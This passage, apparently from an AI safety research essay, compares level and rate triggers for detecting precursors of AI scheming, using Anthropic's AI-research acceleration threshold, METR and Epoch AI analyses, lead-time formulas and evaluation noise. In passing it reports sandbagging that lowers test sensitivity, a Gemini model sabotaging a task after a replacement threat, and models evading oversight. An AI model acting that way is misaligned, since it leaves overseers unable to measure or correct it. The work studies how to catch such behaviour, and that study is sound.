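If a is 1, the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b, so equal gains in ability are equal gains in log-odds. Hard and easy tests can then share a scale that does not stop at 100%. Epoch AI stretches this scale so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Stretching the whole scale evenly multiplies the slopes before and after a change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

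Epoch AI uses logarithms for another measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates this length based on how long the task takes a person. On a log scale, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty, so steady doubling is a straight line. In hours, steady doubling keeps accelerating, so a rate trigger set in hours per year would eventually fire even if the pattern of progress had not changed.

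These are sensible choices for tracking general progress, but neither gives a reason to think that equal steps on the scale are equal steps toward harmful scheming. A level trigger does not require them to be. A developer who wants a rate trigger should at least commit to a scale before seeing the scores, and check whether another plausible scale would change whether the trigger is met.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

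The closest real example of a rate trigger concerns the risk that AI systems speed up AI research. It does not measure scheming or any of its precursors. Anthropic worries that this acceleration could feed on itself, because all the other threats in its policy could then arrive very quickly.

The same policy has a separate threshold for misaligned systems that is more relevant to scheming. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The wording doesn't mention speed, which suggests that the threshold works as a level trigger, though Anthropic doesn't argue for this position.

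Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic will treat the research threshold as crossed in either of two cases. One is a level: its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which combines a rate with a condition on its cause:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the baseline rate. The new rate must be double what the company would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations without significant help from AI.
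- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still more acceleration.

Requiring three generations prevents a single unusual jump from setting the baseline. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers the model.

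Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained when it published version 3.1 in April that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress in capabilities. Anthropic expects doubling this rate to take far more than doubling each researcher's output, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

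The company described the change as a clarification that did not significantly affect the policy's substance, but the two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published five days after version 3.1 took effect, reports a survey in which technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI help. The geometric mean of their estimates was about fourfold, which is well past double under the productivity reading. However, Anthropic estimated that the effect on overall progress was less than twofold.

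Anthropic's policy also specifies a logarithmic scale for measuring progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, double the rate means growth of about 81-fold, because two normal years would produce 9 × 9. On the raw scale, double would be only 18-fold.

Version 3.4 also clarified that Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed when overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. This is because the trend might simply continue if a slowdown from other causes kept cancelling out the help from AI. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch a runaway loop, but it exposes a gap in the April system card. According to the card, if overall progress does not speed up, the company can be "reasonably sure" that AI is not speeding it up. In the case that version 3.4 describes, AI is speeding up research, but the overall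 rate does not show it because other causes are slowing progress.

The case is plausible. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls internal use of recent models a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress, but finds no clear sign of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate.

### How the slope ratio works

To measure whether progress has sped up, Anthropic calculates a slope ratio, which is a change in slope. It introduced the method with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it released in April 2026 only to selected partners for defensive work in cybersecurity. The calculation has four steps:

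1. Combine benchmark results into one score per model by item response theory. Anthropic calls this score the AECI, since it adapts the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from Epoch AI. The calculation draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own.
2. Take the best-scoring configuration of each Anthropic model, and leave out any model that did not beat all the earlier ones.
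3. Choose one model as a breakpoint, then fit one straight line to the early part of the series and another to the late part.
4. Divide the late slope by the early slope.

Anthropic calculated this ratio using three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before its latest release. Depending on the breakpoint, the ratio ranged from 1.86, just short of doubling, to 4.3, far above it.

An invented series shows how much the choice of breakpoint can matter. Six models, released at equal intervals, score 100, 104, 108, 112, 116 and 128. The early slope is 4 wherever the late line starts. If the late line starts at the fifth model, its slope is 12, so the ratio of late to early slope is 3. Starting at the fourth model gives a slope of 8 and a ratio of 2, and starting at the third gives a slope of 6.4 and a ratio of 1.6. All three ratios exceed 1 only because of the unusual sixth score, and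 the largest ratio comes from a late line fitted to just two scores.

To guard against a false signal, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio held up. It also recalculated the index for the date of each past release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time.

The company still found that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the model's lead look larger or smaller. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Sufficiently difficult benchmarks are still scarce. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

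### Why Anthropic judged the threshold uncrossed

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up in the period before Mythos Preview, but concluded that the model did not cross the research threshold, mainly because, after using it extensively, the company did not think the model was close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The official responsible for the policy made this qualitative judgement, and Anthropic acknowledged that its basis was hard to show to outsiders. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

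The system card gives four further reasons why the steeper slope did not amount to a doubling caused by AI.

One explanation is that the gains came from human research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Their accounts are the most direct evidence of the cause, but also the hardest for the company to substantiate publicly, because the details were commercially sensitive.

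A slope ratio also measures a model's contribution to research at least one generation late. A rise in the score up to Mythos Preview can reflect help only from earlier models. Any acceleration that Mythos Preview itself causes will appear in its successors' scores.

The third reason came from a survey of staff productivity. Anthropic estimated that individual productivity gains would have to be roughly ten times larger than staff reported to double overall progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and framing of a similar survey, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. If staff overestimated their gains, Anthropic's conclusion would be more secure, though its tenfold estimate would be less reliable.

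When Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had followed up only on positive claims, which could bias the result.

Most of this reasoning is about cause, so it would apply poorly to a rate trigger for scheming. If a model's stealth score doubled, the model would be just as good at evading oversight whether people or AI systems had done the research behind it. The timing problem would mostly disappear too, because a stealth score measures the tested model's abilities, not its effect on later models. A rate trigger for scheming could therefore be simpler than Anthropic's, and the company would have fewer reasons to dismiss a steep rise.

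### Whether the acceleration lasted

Anthropic fitted a line through its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 AECI points per year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months of progress at the earlier pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which came later, scored only about 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and the method leaves out models that set no record. Leaving them out is sensible for measuring the limit of what a developer can do, but it discards a sign that the faster pace may not have lasted. That sign is ambiguous, because Opus 4.7 continues the Opus line and its score does not show how the new line that began with Mythos Preview progressed.

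By September, Anthropic had scores for several newer models: 159.46 for Claude Mythos 5, 160.73 for Claude Opus 5 and 161.98 for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 put that model about as far above the old trend line as other recent Mythos models. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had moved the whole trend line upward once, without permanently speeding up progress. This matches the invented series at the start of this section, in which the distance above trend stays high after the slope returns to normal.

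The margins of error are much larger than the gaps between these scores. Anthropic also recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, which slightly changes older scores, so the measured rise between two models can change even if the models stay the same.

In November 2026, METR published an assessment that pointed to a lasting acceleration. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least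 on well-specified tasks.

Anthropic and METR disagree partly because they measured different things. Anthropic asked whether progress had sped up again since Mythos Preview. METR's recent period starts in October 2025, before Mythos Preview, so it includes the jump. Roughly, a year at the old pace adds 13.6 points, and a single jump of 5.8 brings the total to 19.4, or 1.4 times the old pace. By this estimate, the jump could explain about half of the acceleration that METR found. METR also saw data on models that Anthropic had not released.

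The causes of the acceleration had changed too. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview came about.

Whether the threshold has been crossed is now in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration from AI below a factor of two, while the private version added that the true figure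 was plausibly higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it. Later in November, Anthropic decided that it had not met the threshold with Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes that decision.

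Outsiders cannot determine from public evidence whether AI R&D at Anthropic has accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Outsiders would need the scores of earlier models, an agreed baseline, and private evidence about causes.

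### Acceleration across the industry

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration across developers using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks.

Epoch AI avoided choosing a breakpoint by hand. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted later scores. It then added another observation and repeated the process. It gave the most weight to errors in the first six months after the cut-off. A curve that merely bends to fit a recent jump tends to do badly in this test because it must also predict later scores.

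Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Two separate lines best described those three, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate.

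WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have trained less heavily for that setting. But the data covered only about a year of models released before reasoning models appeared, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

Epoch AI's factor of two to three and METR's factor of 1.9 measure acceleration from different baselines. Epoch AI compares reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, with their predecessors. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, so it already includes much of the faster progress that Epoch AI found. Against an earlier baseline, the increase in Anthropic's recent pace might look larger. Anthropic's policy compares new progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly, so that a slow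 early period can't make ordinary progress look like a doubling.

Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have trained their models hard. Stealth and situational awareness may not improve in the same way, so a developer would need a long series of scores from tests of those two abilities rather than a general index. Google DeepMind's published series, which covers four Gemini models, is still too short.

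## How much warning each kind of trigger gives

The warning from a level trigger depends on how fast the score is rising when the trigger fires. If the score grows at a steady speed r, it gets from the trigger level L to the danger level T in

lead time = (T − L) / r

In a new hypothetical example, T is 60, L is 40, and generations are four months apart. A score that gains 5 points per generation takes four generations to rise from L to T, so the developer has 16 months. If the score gains 20 points per generation, the developer has only one generation, or four months.

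A developer who knows its response time τ can rearrange the formula to find where the trigger has to be:

L = T − rτ

| Growth per generation | Lead time with L at 40 | L needed for a 4-month response | L needed for a 12-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 months | 55 | 45 |
| 10 | 8 months | 50 | 30 |
| 20 | 4 months | 40 | 0 |

If scores rise by 20 points per generation, a response that takes twelve months has to start when the score is 0, before the tests have detected any ability.

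Both formulas assume that the developer notices as soon as the score passes L, but internal models can improve between tests. If one test gives 39 and the score then rises by 20 points in four months, the next test gives 59, about six days before the score reaches T. Tests that are Δ apart can cost up to Δ of lead time, so a developer who wants to be sure of its response time needs a lower trigger level:

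L = T − r(τ + Δ)

With tests every four months, a trigger at 40 guarantees 12 months of warning instead of 16 if the score grows 5 points per generation, but it doesn't guarantee any warning if the score grows 20 points.

Internal models count because a scheming model could cause harm before release, as Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If the danger is misuse by outsiders, a developer can test a finished model and decide not to release it. But a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use, so lead time ends when the dangerous model exists, which may be well before it is released.

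Slow tests also use up lead time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says that studies of how much AI helps people do harm can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models advance from week to week. It proposes a statistical model that would estimate a study's result from easily obtained benchmark scores, so that researchers could run the full study only for spot checks and when the forecast is above a set threshold. A developer who requires a similar study before responding to a scheming trigger should add the months it takes to τ.

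### A trigger level that moves with progress

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes something close to L = T − rτ in words. The company designs its alert thresholds to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may adjust them, or test more often, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. The safety buffer is the deliberate gap between the trigger level and the danger level, which is rτ in the formula. An alert threshold of this kind is still a level trigger, but its level depends on the speed of progress. That reading is an inference, since the framework contains no formula and the company says only that it "may" make these changes. The approach also doesn't cover the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, because the framework defines alert thresholds only for critical levels.

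*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of this approach a score of 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because Google DeepMind had not explained how large the buffer was or what determined how often it tested. It also objected that the frequency of testing should not depend on noticing a jump, since the jump may already be too large for safeguards to catch up. Any moving threshold has this weakness. A developer who expects growth of 5 points and needs twelve months will set L at 45. If the score then goes from 35 to 55, the developer learns too late that r is 20 and that L should have been 0.

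### Three series compared

A rate trigger added to this example would fire when the score rises by more than 10 points in one generation, while the level trigger would stay at 40.

| Series | Scores | Rate trigger fires at | Level trigger fires at | Warning from rate trigger | Warning from level trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 10, 15, 30, 45, 60 | 30 | 45 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Steady growth | 10, 15, 20 and so on to 60 | never | 40 | none | 16 months |
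| Leap | 28, 33, 38, 63 | 63 | 63 | none | none |

The rate trigger gives more warning in the speed-up case because it fires on the first large rise, whatever the score. If growth increases to g points per generation when the score is s, the rate trigger fires at s + g. That leaves (T − s)/g − 1 generations, rounded up, until the score reaches T. In the table, s and g are both 15, which gives two generations.

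The rate trigger fires before the level trigger only if s + g is below L, so its advantage comes entirely from speed-ups that begin well below the trigger level. If the same speed-up had started from 30, the scores would have been 30, 45 and 60, and both triggers would have fired at 45. A developer could get the same eight months by lowering the level trigger to 30, but that trigger would also fire on the slow series, 24 months before the scores reached the danger level, when most of the precautions could wait.

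The rate trigger gives no warning when a score grows steadily at or below the trigger's set rate. A score that gains exactly 10 points every generation goes from 10 to 60 in 20 months without setting it off. The level trigger gives at least eight months' warning in all such cases, because a score that grows by 10 points or less per generation takes at least two generations to cross a gap of 20 points. The two triggers therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses, which is the usual reason for combining score and speed in one rule.

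The argument that rate triggers warn earlier, then, has three premises that people seldom state:

- Fast growth continues until the score reaches the danger level.
- The speed-up is spread over several generations.
- Somebody can make use of the extra time.

### Whether fast growth continues

Suppose the speed-up had been a single jump, so that the scores went 10, 15, 30, 35, 40 and on to 60 in steps of 5. The rate trigger would still fire at 30, 24 months before the danger level, and the level trigger would fire at 40, 16 months before. Both warnings are longer than in the original series. But a developer who mistook the jump for a new pace would expect scores to reach the danger level in eight months and might rush into restrictions before they were needed. The extra warning from a rate trigger is most useful when the faster growth continues, because the level trigger usually gives enough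 time by itself if growth slows again.

Forecasters can't say which to expect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly level off, slow, stay steady or accelerate dramatically. Developers' investments suggest they expect further gains, though unforeseen technical limits could prevent them. Even Anthropic's record, which has far more data than any precursor score, has supported both a single jump and a lasting acceleration.

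Less is known about the abilities that matter for scheming. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) lists forecasting future models' situational awareness as an open research task and suggests scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute) as a possible method. Until someone does this research, developers can only guess whether a recent rise in situational awareness will continue.

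### Whether the speed-up is gradual enough

Both triggers fail on the leap from 38 to 63, and scheming abilities may arrive just as suddenly. *Declare and Justify* warns that a small increase in scale might take a model from few of the precursor abilities to all of them. It adds that few generations may remain before models become dangerous, which would leave little chance to build a track record of forecasts. Having so few generations would also be a problem for a rate trigger based on an average over three or four of them.

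A score can jump even without a new model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark of hacking skills on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. With better scaffolding (the software and instructions around a model), the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them given several attempts. A rate trigger that compares one generation with the next would not fire. A level trigger could, but only if somebody ran the test again with the new scaffolding.

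More frequent tests would split some large jumps in score into smaller steps. If the developer had tested five snapshots during training and found scores of 43, 48, 53, 58 and 63, the level trigger would have fired at 43. The rate trigger, measured from the previous model's 38, would have fired only at 53. So when the previous model's score is already close to L, more frequent testing favours the level trigger. Such testing would help less if the ability appeared all at once during training.

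### Whether anyone can use the extra time

On the speed-up series, the rate trigger gives eight months of warning and the level trigger gives four, so the rate trigger helps only with responses that take between four and eight months. A developer should check whether any of its responses fall in that range before measuring rates.

Research may well fall outside that window. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that research programmes take years. It recommends that safety policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is much worse than developing tests for it too early. In the formula, this means choosing r from the high end of its plausible range, which lowers L. If τ is two years and generations are four months apart, even growth of 10 points per generation puts L at 0. Basic research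 on detecting scheming then has to begin without waiting for either kind of trigger, although a trigger could still determine when to expand it.

The developer may also fail to act on the warning. Barnett and Thiergart expect strong economic and political pressure to find a quick, incomplete fix once a trigger has fired, or to argue that the science of testing is too young to justify slowing down. A rate trigger is more exposed to this pressure because it fires while the score is still low and the model does not appear dangerous, which makes the warning easier to explain away than one based on what the model can already do.

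### The gap between precursor and danger

The formulas treat the precursor and the danger as two points on one scale, with L safely below T, but in practice they are often different abilities. Barnett and Thiergart describe each test as covering a range of further scaling that the developer assumes is safe, with less confidence as scaling continues. The next test has to come before scaling exceeds that range. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish three cases.

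The gap is meant to be large enough for the developer to put safeguards in place, as it is in the steady series, where four generations separate 40 from 60.

The gap can also be too small for the testing schedule, as in the leap from 38 to 63. More frequent tests help. A rate trigger can also help if the precursor is a graded score that was already speeding up below L, but not if the precursor is something a model either has or lacks, because then there is no rate to measure.

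In the worst case, neither trigger gives any warning. This could happen if a new training method improves a model's situational awareness and its stealth in the same step.

*Declare and Justify* argues that nobody has a method for predicting how large the gap is, or whether there is one, so a developer can't tell beforehand which case it is in. Compute is also an unreliable measure of the gap, because a model can cross it through better algorithms and improvements made after training, with no increase in compute.

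Google DeepMind's thresholds for other risks show how much the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level can vary. For hacking, the alert came at least one model generation before the critical level, which Gemini 3 Pro still had not reached. But when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical level too. Later analysis showed that it had not.

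Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but that nobody should rely on it to give warning before a catastrophe. They recommend red lines much more conservative than would be needed if tests were reliable, which here means a lower L.

### How late testers notice a crossing

A test can also be run on time and still miss an ability that the model has. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the delay this causes. It places danger on a single scale and gives the tests at each level u a sensitivity k(u), the rate at which they detect an ability that is present. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

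Let y* be the threshold and y the model's true level, now above it. The probability that no test has yet revealed the crossing is

P(undetected) = exp(−∫ k(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

If k is constant, this is exp(−k(y − y*)). The chance of remaining ignorant shrinks as the model moves further past the threshold, and it shrinks faster when the tests are more sensitive.

Let C be the probability that the testers never notice, which is the same expression with y at the top of the scale. The expected lag, given that they do notice, is

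E(lag) = (1 / (1 − C)) × ∫ t s(t) dt

where s(t) is the probability density of first noticing the crossing t time steps after it happens.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by 1 per time step. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results they give for strong and weak testing. They then lower the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests.

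| Testing | Chance of missing the crossing | Expected lag if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | almost none | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to 6, then sparse | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to 6, then sparse | about 40% | 1.27 steps |

In the weak scenario, cutting the harder tests makes a missed crossing about four times as likely but shortens the expected lag, because the average excludes misses and the cuts turn many late discoveries into misses. If every miss counts as a lag of five steps, the full distance to the top of the scale, the cuts raise the average from about 1.8 steps to 2.8. An evaluator that reports only the average lag for the crossings it detected can therefore appear to improve when its testing has become worse.

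For a level trigger, imperfect detection works like a higher trigger level. With constant sensitivity, the true score rises an average of 1/k points above L before anybody notices. If that average is 5 points, a trigger at 40 behaves like one at 45. In the earlier example, the lead time then drops from 16 months to 12, or from four months to three.

Unlike a level trigger, a rate trigger is unaffected if the estimate is always about 5 points too low, because the error cancels out when one generation is compared with the next. But if the tests are less sensitive at higher levels, the estimate falls further below the true level, and a real speed-up looks like slow progress. When the evaluators add better tests, the estimate catches up, and the developer sees a sudden rise that may have happened two generations ago.

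Bova and colleagues consider almost this situation in a set of scenarios for governments. New tests show much faster growth in several dangerous capabilities, which may mean either that danger has started to rise faster or that earlier tests understated it. In both cases they would require more extensive testing, including follow-up tests. This is in effect a rate trigger, though they don't call it one, and more testing is a sensible response to a signal with two possible causes. In another scenario, danger is approaching a threshold and more capable models are about to appear. Here they suggest that governments consider making developers scale up in small steps, which would divide a large jump into smaller rises that a trigger could catch.

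Bova and colleagues also find that a developer can disable one kind of trigger by how it spends its testing budget. If all the tests are set at the threshold, the developer can't see the score climbing towards it or calculate a rate. If they are all set just above the latest model's score, the estimates fall further behind over time, and a developer who relies on past trends recognises a change of pace too late. They recommend splitting the budget between the two kinds of test.

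The numbers in the model are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer the sensitivity of any real test, and their assumption that false alarms never happen favours every trigger. They list deliberate underperformance, which is the main worry for scheming, among the things that could lower sensitivity as models become more dangerous.

### Forecasting an ability during training

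*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) offers some direct evidence on how much warning a precursor can give. It covers a single training run, in which an ability may appear abruptly even though the model's overall error has been falling smoothly. The ability was induction, which means continuing a sequence by finding an earlier copy of it in the text. Its known precursor is an internal component that attends to the previous token (a word or part of a word).

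Howe trained 30 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The alarm was a level trigger that went off when the precursor's score reached 0.10, a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of training. The runs set off the alarm in almost the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on the model's error matched that order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it detected the change more than it forecast it.

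An early trigger is of little use if it also fires when nothing is coming. To measure false alarms, Howe built 33 runs in which induction could not develop, either because it would not help with the training data or because the network had too few layers. In the original artificial language, an alarm based on the precursor alone raised no false alarms. Howe then designed a language to provoke them, in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction. There, the same alarm fired in all ten runs where induction could not develop. An alarm that also required early signs of induction raised no false alarms in either language, and in the second it gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning.

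Developers have reason to improve situational awareness whether or not scheming follows, so a trigger based on it alone could fire for every generation of models, whether the threshold is a level or a rate of change. Adding a second condition, such as stealth, may prevent more false alarms than choosing a better threshold.

In Howe's results, halving the learning rate or the batch size, two basic training settings, made the gap between alarm and ability about 2.3 times as long. Over 80 runs, the alarm came at a roughly constant 84% of the way to the ability. If an ability appeared on day 100 of a training run, the alarm would come on about day 84, giving about 16 days' notice, and a run twice as fast would give about 8. The lead-time formula also keeps this proportion constant, because a score that climbs steadily from 0 reaches L at L/r and T at T/r, and the ratio of those two times is the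 same at any speed.

Howe froze the forecasting rules before testing them on fresh runs with new settings. Forecast intervals based on a fixed number of steps contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs on a wider network and 9 of 10 on a new language. Intervals based on the proportion contained it in 5 of 5 runs at a new learning rate.

A developer could use sixteen days' notice to pause a training run or tighten access to the model, but not to carry out research. Howe also does not claim that the method works on the most capable models. The study covers one ability in very small networks, and most abilities that worry safety researchers have no known internal precursor. In the main experiment, the models' early behaviour contained no information about timing, and most precursor tests for scheming collect this kind of evidence. A company trains each of its largest models only once, so it cannot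 learn the proportion from a set of similar runs or measure false alarms on blocked runs. In separate experiments, the forecasters that best avoided false alarms under familiar conditions failed when Howe changed the training method, which developers routinely do between generations of models.

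## Noise in the jump from one model to the next

The lead times above assume that every score is exact. A real score depends partly on which tasks the evaluators chose and partly on chance, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A rate trigger compares the scores of two models, so it is affected by the error in both.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger set that the evaluators could have used. The standard error of a score is roughly how far it typically falls from the score on that whole set. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it is

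SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that passes 30% of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The variance is the square of the standard error, and if the errors in two scores are independent, the variances add when one score is subtracted from the other:

SE of the jump = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Each model's score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the jump between them has a standard error of 6.5 points. By the usual 95% convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points here. If one model scores 30% and the next scores 40%, evaluators can't rule out that the two are equally able.

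Adding tasks reduces the noise, but slowly. According to Miller's planning formula, evaluators working with scores around 30% need about 330 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point rise, and about 1,300 tasks for a 5-point rise.

Google DeepMind's situational awareness set has eleven tests. With so few tests, a score of 30% has a standard error of 14 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of almost 20 points. A jump from one model to the next must therefore exceed about 38 points, or roughly four tests, to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

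That figure is rough. The formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, and eleven is not many. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated results with known true scores. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every attempt, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the result were certain. A Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, allows for a true success rate of up to 16% after 20 failures in a row.

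Gemini 3 Pro passed three of the eleven tests. Under the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues prefer, a successor would have to pass eight for the increase to be distinguishable from noise. Fisher's exact test, an older method that they consider too cautious for small samples, requires nine. Phuong and colleagues chose the same number as the cut-off for the set, so a rate trigger that relied on Fisher's test would fire no earlier than a level trigger at that cut-off.

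These calculations treat the eleven tests as a sample of the many ways to test situational awareness. A developer who cares only about those eleven can ignore the uncertainty from the choice of tests and count only the smaller uncertainty from variation between repeated attempts at each test.

### Reducing the noise and what it costs

The cheapest improvement is to give both models the same tasks. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both, so part of the error cancels out. If the two scores have equal variance σ² and their results on individual tasks have a correlation of ρ, then

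variance of the jump = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the two models' results on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between their scores halves, and the jump needed on 100 tasks drops from 13 points to 9. For this comparison, the developer has to keep the older model available, keep old tasks even after writing better ones, and keep the old ones out of the newer model's training data.

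Evaluators can also run each task several times. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats help less and less, because they don't reduce the noise from the choice of questions. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random to steady the score, since that changes the behaviour being tested.

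However, repeats and variants of a task don't count as new tasks. Many questions in one reading test were about the same passages, and the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for this. Tests for scheming often consist of many variations on a few scenarios, so they have the same problem.

A developer can also fit a straight line through more than two generations. If the generations are evenly spaced and each score has an independent error with variance σ², the slope of a line through k scores has variance

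12σ² / (k(k² − 1))

The table applies this to a rate trigger that fires when the slope exceeds 10 points per generation. The standard errors are based on an assumed error of 4.6 points per score. The last column uses the speed-up series from the comparison of lead times, extended back so that it runs 0, 5, 10, 15, 30, 45, 60. The danger level is 60, and generations are four months apart.

| Scores fitted | Variance of slope | Standard error | Chance of a false alarm if true growth is 5 | Warning on the speed-up series |
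|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2σ² | 6.5 | 22% | 8 months |
| 3 | σ²/2 | 3.2 | 6% | 4 months |
| 4 | σ²/5 | 2.0 | 0.7% | 4 months |
| 5 | σ²/10 | 1.4 | 0.03% | none |

A slope through five scores almost never gives a false alarm, but it still includes the slow early generations when the score reaches the danger level. With three or four scores, the rate trigger fires when the score reaches 45, which is also when the level trigger, set at 40, fires. In this example, any averaging eliminates the rate trigger's head start.

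### Errors that more tasks do not remove

Suppose a developer has 10,000 tasks, so the standard error of a jump between two models that score around 30% is only 0.65 points. If a change in the prompt adds 5 points to the newer model's score, the developer will be very confident, but wrong, that the jump reflects a real rise.

An error that affects both models equally cancels out of the jump, but anything that changes between one round of tests and the next can distort it. The wording of prompts can matter a great deal. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a summary by Google DeepMind researchers of two of their studies, includes a scenario in which a Gemini model summarises a budget spreadsheet that recommends replacing it. Deleting the threat of replacement, a sentence about wiping the model's weights, cut sabotage from 6.2% of runs to 0.2%. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi,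 Makins and colleagues, 2026) measures such effects by varying twelve features of a model's surroundings and estimating how much each one changes its unsanctioned behaviour. The practical answer for a developer with a rate trigger is to rerun the old model whenever the prompts or tools change.

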